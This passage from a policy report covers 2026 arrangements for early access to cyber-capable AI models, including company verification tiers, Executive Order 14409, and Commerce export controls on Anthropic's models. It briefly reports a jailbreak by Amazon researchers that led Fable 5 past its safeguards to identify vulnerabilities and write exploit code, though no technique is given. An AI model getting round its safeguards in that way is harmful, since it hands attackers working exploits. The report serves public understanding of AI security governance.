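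The tiers changed what the model would refuse. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, while verified individuals met fewer obstacles when asking for help with security work. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this version refused fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model. It could also help with binary reverse engineering, which means examining a finished program for flaws or malicious functions without its source code.

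OpenAI also limited where customers could use its permissive models. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* mentions possible restrictions on some other companies' platforms and for customers with "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI keeps no record of their requests. In both cases OpenAI would find it harder to notice an approved user preparing an attack.

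A second OpenAI programme, Daybreak, gave defenders access to a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised tasks, according to Anti-Abuse (2026).

### A closed list or open applications

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so its partners received a capability that ordinary customers could not buy from Anthropic. OpenAI's customers could already use GPT-5.4, and verification mainly removed restrictions. Verified defenders therefore had an advantage only as long as the standard safeguards held, because an attacker who got past those safeguards could use much of the same ability without being verified.

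A closed list lets the developer start with the software that most people depend on and gives it few accounts to monitor, but the developer must know which organisations matter. Open applications can reach a capable researcher the developer has never heard of, but an identity document doesn't show what an applicant intends to do. Verification also favours people who can document their work in the form the developer expects.

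OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differed less in practice than Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) suggested. The article contrasted OpenAI's wider verification with Anthropic's access for roughly 40 organisations, but Willison noted that OpenAI's best security tools still required a separate application. By May, Anthropic had also opened a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could have some safeguards lifted on its publicly available models.

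In October Anthropic extended that programme to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply, and the company aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and the development of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each, and they must provide evidence of their work.
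- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government.

Existing Glasswing members moved to the third tier. Some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service so that nobody can use it), remain forbidden in all three tiers. Within six months of launching Glasswing, Anthropic had begun taking open applications alongside its closed list, with stricter checks for more dangerous work.

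### Objections to company-chosen partners

Most of the named launch partners were large American technology companies, and early access could be worth money to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Anthropic's model through their cloud services, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that compete with those of firms outside the programme. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* notes that the first rollout left most of Anthropic's business customers without the capability. Anthropic replied that repairing widely used software also protects the organisations that rely on it and their billions of users. This is a good argument for including the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for including a bank, whose repairs mostly protect its own customers.

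Small utilities had a more serious complaint. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had included few organisations in power, water and health care, and the expansion was partly meant to correct this. But a test based on harm to 100 million people still favours large operators and suppliers. A small town's waterworks could benefit if its software supplier belonged to the programme, but it would get no help with its own code or settings. Anthropic agreed that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said it could not yet admit them because nobody had developed safeguards strong enough for general release.

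Anthropic later found a partial answer, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). From August, business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code, but they could not give the model their own instructions. They received a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic also planned to build the model into partners' security products in the same way. A hospital could then benefit from the model through a product it already used, and an attacker who obtained the hospital's password could not simply ask the model for an attack tool.

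Many open-source maintainers received the model's findings without having asked for them. The original $4 million in donations was small beside the $100 million in usage credits, and credits do not give volunteers more time. In August Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and repair flaws. Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost once the credits ran out.

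Each added partner also gives attackers another network to target. Partners did not receive the weights, so an intruder in a partner's network could not copy the model, but might use it through a stolen account or copy the partner's list of unpatched flaws. Losing the list may be more dangerous, because the developer can close a stolen account but cannot take back knowledge of the flaws. To limit this risk, Anthropic later required background checks, devices controlled by the organisation, and login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their credentials) for its two higher tiers. It also keeps records of most customers' requests to look for misuse. These measures protect access to the model better than they protect its findings, which partners need to share with the people who write the patches.

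Even a well-chosen and well-guarded list leaves open who should draw it up. Zvi asks who counts as the "we" that decides when more people may have the model. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be best placed to do this work. In April and May 2026, however, each company still set its own terms, and an organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI turned away had no outside authority to appeal to.

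## The June 2026 executive order: 30 days for the government before trusted partners

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the federal government a part in choosing who receives a cyber-capable model early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made that choice largely on their own. Section 3 contains the provisions on release.

Section 3 gives officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified process for deciding which models count as covered frontier models and a voluntary framework for the companies that develop them. It places no duties on developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and only consult NIST, whose centre had been testing frontier models since 2024.

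### Which models count

The order does not define the "advanced cyber capabilities" that the agencies must assess under Section 3(a), and the benchmarking process is secret. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the definition of a covered model is the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out.

The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The sentence that gives the Director this power follows a clause about the threshold, so it could refer to setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. The law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to cover judgements on individual models, as does *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

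A third firm, Ropes & Gray, stresses that an intelligence agency will apply criteria the public had no chance to comment on, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. However, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews.

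David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former "AI czar", still advised the president. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he wrote that the people discussing the order had agreed to apply it only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". That would include Mythos but not an update from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

Section 3 contains no such exception. The order permits officials to set the threshold either as a fixed level of ability or by how far a model exceeds those already available. With a fixed level, every later model of equal strength will pass, including minor updates, and the number of covered models will grow as the industry improves. Few models will qualify under the relative measure.

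### What a developer may do, and for how long

Section 3(b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

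Wilson Sonsini points out that the government has no deadline for answering the developer's question. This could lengthen the process, because the clause on access applies to models that are already covered. Officials presumably need to test a model before they can classify it, and the order leaves open whether that testing counts toward the 30 days. If it doesn't, the government could have a model for considerably longer than a month.

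The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so three days of access would also fit its wording. Evaluators who need several weeks have no assurance that they will get them. Some accounts describe the maximum as a fixed period. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "a window of 30 days", and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says the government receives exclusive access for 30 days.

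The order also does not specify what kind of access the government gets. Wilson Sonsini assumes that the government will hold a copy of the model, but officials could have "access" to a model that stays on the developer's computers, as British testers did in 2023. The kind of access affects what evaluators can study and how much damage a leak could do.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse or leak the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework has to supply the terms of each. Limits on use may matter most to a developer, because the order does not state whether agencies may only test the model or may also use it for other purposes, such as searching foreign networks for weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service adds two risks for participants: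 officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the sensitive details that accumulate in federal systems may attract attackers.

The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no limit on their number, and it does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) warns that this gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", since organisations left off the list may be less prepared for new attacks. The paper still considers the arrangement worthwhile despite its drawbacks, arguing that without it the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

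Section 3 includes no procedure for responding to an adverse finding. If evaluators discovered on the twentieth day that a model could break into hospital networks, the order would not extend the window or require the developer to change anything. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the government and the developer may disagree about the remedy, and that fixes take time even when they agree. It concludes that a developer could apparently release the model over the government's objections.

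### Before partners or before the public

The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* and CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reported. Many other accounts count back from public release, including Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), WIRED, Fortune (2026) and the law firm Fenwick.

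The mistake, if it is one, began before the order was signed. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described a summary of the draft under which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did little to correct it. The fact sheet omits the number of days and describes the framework as giving the government "secure early access for trusted partners", which merges the government window with the partner stage.

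Suppose a developer plans to launch a covered model to the public on June 1, 2027, after a partner stage of six weeks, and the government uses its full 30 days. The two readings give these calendars:

| | Counted from partner release (the order's wording) | Counted from public release |
|---|---|---|
| Government receives the model | March 21 | May 2 |
| Trusted partners receive it | April 20 | April 20 |
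| Public receives it | June 1 | June 1 |
| Government's time before partners | 30 days | None; partners are 12 days ahead |
| Government's time before the public | 72 days | 30 days |

Under the order's wording, the developer needs a testable model six weeks earlier than if the 30 days were counted from public release, but the government gets access before any other outsider. Counting from public release could give partners access before the government, which would then have little chance to assess the model before helping to decide who should get it. A developer could avoid that by withholding the model from partners until May 2 or later, but they would then have at most 30 days with it before public release.

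The gap between the two calendars equals the length of the partner stage, which the order does not fix. A developer could keep a model with partners for a day or for a year. The wording also fits badly if a developer skips the partner stage, because there is no partner release to count back from. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read the order as expecting a narrower release to partners first, but nothing in it requires one.

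Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises businesses that build on frontier models to check whether their contracts allow for delays caused by government access. A business that plans for a 30-day delay may wait much longer if trusted partners receive the model next.

### From 90 days to 30

On May 6, before the order, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, raised the possibility of a much stricter scheme. He said in a television interview that future models might go through a process and reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, so the comparison implied that AI models would also need government approval before release.

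By May 20 the White House had a draft with a 90-day window. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead. Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives the following afternoon, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had called the president that morning without his own staff knowing. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also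 spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Musk denied killing the order, according to the headline of The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

The industry was not united. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Scheduling may also have contributed to the delay. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the signing at such short notice.

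Officials revived the order over the following days. WIRED's sources credit White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The sources also describe a meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day without a public ceremony.

Several reports then described the abandoned draft as mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says a voluntary window replaced a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period", and WIRED writes that the earlier proposal would have required companies to provide access. An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing both the shorter window and a voluntary framework, when others wanted a mandatory one.

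The draft contradicts the claim that it was mandatory. Politico published a leaked copy on May 22 (Cai, 2026, *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*), and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The draft describes a "voluntary framework" under which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days" before release to "other trusted partners". It also contains, word for word, the signed order's disclaimer of any licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

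Earlier, some officials may have wanted a mandatory scheme. Insurance Journal (2026) mentions deliberations about requiring government approval, and Hassett's remark fits that account. But the document that Trump declined to sign on May 21 was already voluntary, so if Sacks won the argument for a voluntary framework, he or his allies had done so before the White House cancelled the signing.

The draft and the signed order are otherwise almost the same. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, identifies only one other notable change: consultation with NIST goes through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly to NIST's director. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because "practically the same document" became law. *New Light-Touch Trump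 AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the research institute CSIS, describes the 30 days as a likely compromise between officials worried about national security and those worried about innovation.

Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" that would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The history of Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough check of this claim. If the government had received the model on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using it widely, and had it alone for the full period, partners could have started on March 10 under a 14-day window, March 26 under a 30-day one, and May 25 under a 90-day one. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7. A 30-day window would probably have delayed the earliest of them, whereas a 90-day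 window would have delayed all of them until well after the launch.

Sacks's claim is therefore plausible if a company needs a month for its own final checks and can let the government test at the same time, but weaker if partners are ready to start sooner. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the 90-day draft, also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to handle a long queue of models, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months.

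### Covered models for agencies, hospitals and banks

Section 2 of the order, on defending computer systems, provides a second route to covered frontier models. It tells CISA to issue directives and guidance that help public bodies and operators of essential services obtain these models where appropriate. Many of these organisations, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, are of the kind that Project Glasswing had largely missed.

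Wilson Sonsini suggests that the government could act here as a conduit between developers and the operators of essential services, but its power in that role is limited. A Binding Operational Directive, CISA's strongest instrument under this section, binds civilian federal agencies but cannot oblige a developer to supply a model or a hospital to use one. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how the government would pay for expanded tools for states and local authorities.

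CISA had until July 2 to issue its directives and guidance on access to covered models, but the other agencies had until August 1 to determine which models were covered. CISA might therefore have had to issue guidance on a category that had not yet been defined.

The order also does not explain how the hospitals and banks in Section 2 relate to the trusted partners in Section 3. A rural hospital might receive a model as a trusted partner, since one purpose of the partner stage is to protect critical infrastructure, or it might receive the model months later through a CISA programme. In the example above, the hospital could start on April 20 as a trusted partner, but the order gives no way to work out a date for the CISA route.

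Agencies may want to use a model as soon as it arrives. The White House science office wrote, in the post that Sacks endorsed, that developers would share models "to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defenses". This suggests officials see the 30 days partly as time to repair government systems. Three days after the order, Trump signed a national-security memorandum directing agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 2 also creates a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

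### How voluntary the framework is

A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the order. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) prevents officials from citing Section 3 as authority for a licensing system. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that an order this voluntary "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes both. Thierer is referring to pressure that a developer could feel even without a legal duty.

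Federal contracts are the most obvious source of such pressure. Levi and colleagues expect that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government work, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. The law firm Linklaters presents the same point as a benefit, saying that taking part may put a developer in a better position for procurement. Arnold & Porter warns that agencies may build incentives around the framework because the order does not specify the consequences of staying out, and that voluntary standards may later become requirements for selling to the government.

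Section 3(c) would probably not stop agencies from making participation a condition of their contracts. Such a condition is not a licence in the ordinary sense, because a company that loses a contract can still release its model. The disclaimer also applies only to "this section", meaning Section 3, so it does not cover CISA's directives, which come from Section 2. Wilson Sonsini notes that agencies often write those directives into their contracts. The firms made these predictions soon after the signing, and the order itself does not make any contract depend on participation. The predictions matter mainly to developers that sell heavily to the government.

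Ropes & Gray describes a slower process, in which most leading companies join a framework and courts, customers and investors come to treat it as the standard of care for the rest. That could happen quickly, since five leading developers already have agreements with CAISI. But competition discourages companies from taking part, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge, because those that do may launch later than those that don't. Foreign developers face an even harder choice because, as Ropes & Gray points out, submitting a model to an American signals-intelligence agency could raise security concerns in their home countries.

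The classified criteria make it harder for developers to refuse or object on informed grounds. A developer may learn that its model is covered without learning which results put it over the threshold, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers will have limited ability to challenge a designation. The order contains no appeal procedure and, under Section 5(c), creates no right enforceable against the government. A company therefore could not sue based on the order alone if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days or treated the framework as compulsory despite the disclaimer.

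A wrong designation has little effect within the framework, because the developer can decline the next step, but it becomes more serious if other parts of the government attach consequences to the label. Section 3(c) does not mention export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, but Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model "a strong candidate" for them. The firm also notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial resources for national defence, to require information from AI developers.

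Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The government could therefore leave the 30-day window voluntary and still restrict a particular model under one of those laws.

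## Summer 2026: one developer's models withdrawn, another's held to approved partners

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released. Two weeks later, OpenAI replaced a planned public launch with a small preview at the government's request. Officials had until August 1 to write the order's voluntary framework, so neither company had an agreed procedure to follow.

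### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the government had approved the release, but its only source for this is one unnamed person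 close to the company.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, according to the R Street Institute.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the bar covered a French student in Boston as well as one in Paris. Employees who share a business account may also hold different nationalities. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, so Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by leaving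 the models on while it checked its customers' nationalities.

On Sunday, June 14, cybersecurity and technology executives asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* counted more than a hundred. The executives wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Mythos 5 was unavailable, but Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected, so some partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

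### The law behind the letter

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, an online law journal, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that export semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick's letter formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban, but Anthropic did not have a licence to export the models.

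Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, it may need the same licence as if it had sent them to India.

This rule probably doesn't cover someone typing a question to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or source code. The Commerce bureau that administers the rules has treated cloud computing as a service outside them, and in 2016 it explained that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that foreign users might copy the model through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the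 answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts finished software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government's legal position. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the framework "facially plausible" and suggested that Commerce might treat dangerous answers, such as those that help someone build tools for cyber attacks, as controlled technology. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law already did so.

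The legal case was strongest for employees who handle the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Another weakness of the letter was that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used that power. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

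### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, giving the government's side, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain what those users could do with them.

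Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these tests are right, Fable gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in resuming sales. By its account, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

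Anthropic repaired the weakness by training a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help, so the repair may have reassured officials more than it hindered attackers.

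The two sides also had no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could obtain the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a framework might have made export controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026).

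Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Its later request to OpenAI suggests that its concern about cyber capabilities extended beyond Anthropic, though it treated OpenAI much more gently.

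### Who regained access, and on what terms

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after June 12. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to the company's co-founder Tom Brown that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, regained access under this letter. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait for access.

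Lutnick listed the approved organisations in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. Foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations could also use the model. Commerce had thus dropped the part of its Mythos 5 restriction that covered these employees, which had the firmest legal basis, and kept the more doubtful part that covered ordinary customers.

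Fable 5 remained offline. The public had received this heavily protected model on June 9, the same day that partners received the freer one. For several days from June 26, selected American institutions could use the freer model while the public had neither. The government had in effect created a short partner stage after the public release.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, the German broadcaster, Lutnick set out what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

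- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

He added that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic published a longer list of promises about future models. It said it would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. It would also assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. It did not specify how many days of access officials would get. However, the government could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, whereas a developer that ignores the executive order faces no penalty under it.

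### GPT-5.6, from June 26 to July 9

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, including at White House meetings that chief executive Sam Altman attended in early June. The company thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman had planned an "open access launch" and announced the change as "bad news" in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

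On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI began the preview with about 20 companies, reportedly all American. Reports differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. Axios wrote that the government had "approved" their participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" their participation with the government. A company can share a list just to inform officials, but Axios's account of customer-by-customer approval suggests that officials could reject a name. Neither account shows who first proposed the partners.

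OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, but in the same post it also attributed the "phased release" to the model's greater capabilities and to uncertainty about how people might combine it with other tools. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. Altman's post shows that OpenAI had considered the model ready for an open launch, so the government's request is the better explanation for the small preview.

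OpenAI said in the same announcement that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the preview as the quickest route to a broad release while the government worked out the executive order's framework.

The White House said on July 7 that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. A day later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. In a television interview, Altman called the process "very productive" and said there were things to improve next time.

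GPT-5.6 broadly followed the order's sequence before the framework existed, with roughly a month for the government, 13 days for partners, and then general release. But OpenAI wrote only that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities", which may mean briefings and demonstrations, so it is unclear whether government evaluators used the model themselves for the whole month.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
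|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-licence requirement | Export-licence requirement | Government request; OpenAI cited no legal order |
| Who chose the users during the restriction | Nobody had access | Commerce approved the list of June 26 | OpenAI shared the names; Axios reported that the government approved them |
| Delay | 19 days offline, after three days on sale | 14 days until Commerce cleared the first users | 13 days from the planned open launch to the public launch |
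| Stated reason | Jailbreak and possible foreign military-intelligence use | The same | Government request, according to OpenAI, which also cited stronger capabilities |

Anthropic's delay was only about a week longer than OpenAI's, but its customers lost a product they may already have built into their work, while OpenAI's were waiting for one they had never used. The export controls also covered a model that had gone only to selected defenders, although the reported jailbreak involved the public version.

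### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had called for. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that companies take part voluntarily.

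The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, ranks them by urgency and coordinates checks on whether they are real. It is also meant to "reduce duplicative scanning efforts" and send repair instructions to defenders in government and business, according to the announcement quoted by Inside Privacy (2026). This could ease the heavy load on maintainers, which Project Glasswing had exposed. The White House (2026) described the system as using the government's "existing authorities and resources", which does not suggest new money for writing patches.

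Three days later, CNBC reported a much larger role for Gold Eagle in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was taking steps to dictate which organisations could use the latest models. One unnamed person said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get access. CNBC also cited one person as saying that future partner programmes would need explicit government approval for each list of partners. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose control over who joined Project Glasswing and Daybreak.

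A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The official said testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeated the approval requirement as established fact, but it relied on CNBC and added no source of its own. The purpose quoted from the Gold Eagle announcement concerns finding and repairing flaws, not choosing who may use a model. The clearinghouse could still be a convenient place to draw up partner lists, because its staff will learn which organisations maintain important software and which of them act on reports. As of July 17, however, there was very little evidence that all future lists would need approval.

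The government had nevertheless begun to influence partner lists before Gold Eagle existed, as Lutnick's annex for Mythos 5 shows.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but several critics argued that the government had created one anyway.

Dean Ball, a former White House official who had contributed to the administration's AI strategy, called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing". In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he complained above all that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. He predicted that without a standard, the government would refuse every request for a public release. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the question, but he presented the argument as his own.

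He also thought that delay was unusually expensive for AI developers. They recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay takes up about a tenth of it. Delay can also slow safety improvements, because developers need to see how large numbers of people use a model before refining its safeguards.

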